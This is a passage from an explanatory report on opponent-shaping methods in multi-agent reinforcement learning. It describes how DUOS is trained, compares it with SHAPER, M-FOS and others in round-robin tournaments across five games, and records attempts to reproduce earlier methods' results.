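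Cooperation between two copies of DUOS reaches 99.8% by the end of a lifetime, and copies trained from different random seeds behave much the same way. Training encourages this because, in self-play, each copy gets credit for the average of both copies' returns. If one copy defects while the other cooperates, the defector earns 5, but both receive credit for only 2.5, less than the 3 they get when both cooperate. The stated justification is that the same rule plays both sides of a symmetric game, so raising the average also raises what one copy can expect. That is true when copies meet, but the result doesn't show cooperation emerging between agents that each maximise only their own reward.

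### The tournament

Lee and colleagues entered DUOS in round-robin tournaments in five games. A method's score was its average reward against the other entrants, not counting matches against itself. They then rescaled each game's scores so that the best entrant got 1 and the worst got 0. Four methods played all five games:

| Method | IPD | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
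|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.680 | 0.815 |
| SHAPER | 0.631 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.713 |
| M-FOS | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.844 | 0.614 |
| Naive learner | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.868 | 0.637 | 0.302 | 0.391 |

DUOS won the IPD tournament despite losing six of its eight match-ups, because players were ranked by reward rather than by their margin over an opponent. DUOS and M-FOS earned about the same from naive learners (3.96 and 3.88 a round). DUOS earned more than M-FOS against LOLA (2.58 and 1.66), because DUOS and LOLA often ended up cooperating.

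The overall ranking depends heavily on Chicken. Raw scores there ranged only from 1.34 to 1.56, in a game with payoffs from 0 to 4, but rescaling stretched this range to fill the whole scale. Without Chicken, SHAPER's average would be 0.88 and DUOS's 0.81. SHAPER and M-FOS did badly in Chicken because they had practised only against naive learners, which swerve. They mostly crashed when playing each other or DUOS.

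DUOS applied the rule it had learned in the IPD to Chicken and the stag hunt without further training. Training on each game raised its score in both. In Chicken, however, the retrained rule gave way to an opponent that kept going straight, so its exploitability rose from 0.02 to 0.89.

The Coin Game has too many situations for the rule to adjust each one separately, so Lee and colleagues had it scale an ordinary policy gradient step instead. After each episode, the rule chose a multiplier between −1 and 1 for each of nine situations, defined by which coin each player had last picked up. Training drove all nine multipliers to about 1, which leaves the step unchanged, so DUOS's 0.680 in this game came from plain policy gradient, without any shaping. Lee and colleagues suspect the design caused this, since the rule could only shrink or reverse the usual step.

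### Trying to reproduce earlier methods

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce a known result for each competing method. They wrote down almost all of the tests and pass marks in advance.

| Method | Outcome of the check |
|---|---|
| LOLA | IPD result matched (−1.04 a round, published −1.06) |
| M-FOS | IPD result matched; Coin Game scores higher than published |
| SHAPER | Passed in matching pennies; fell slightly short in the IPD |
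| COALA-PG | Extortion of naive learners reproduced; cooperation in a mixed group not reproduced |
| LOQA | Passed on 1 of 3 seeds with the paper's settings, and 0 of 3 with the released code's |
| Advantage Alignment | Passed on 0 of 6 seeds |

The researchers left LOQA and Advantage Alignment out of the tournament after failing to reproduce their results. These failures don't prove that the original results were wrong. The released Advantage Alignment code doesn't cover the IPD experiment, so the researchers rebuilt the method on LOQA's code. The original paper doesn't give the experiment's payoffs either, and the method failed with both sets they tried. The LOQA failure is harder to explain this way, because LOQA's code was released.

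COALA-PG had no released code, so its entry was a reconstruction, trained only against naive learners. It played only the IPD and came last. This ranking is weak evidence about the full method, since Meulemans and colleagues had argued that cooperation requires a mixed group. More worryingly, the reconstruction failed to cooperate in such a group, even with the number of optimisation steps used in the COALA-PG paper.

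Later successes with these methods come partly from the researchers who developed them. Weis and colleagues' paper shares three authors with the COALA-PG paper, and Piche and colleagues' paper shares three with the original Advantage Alignment paper.
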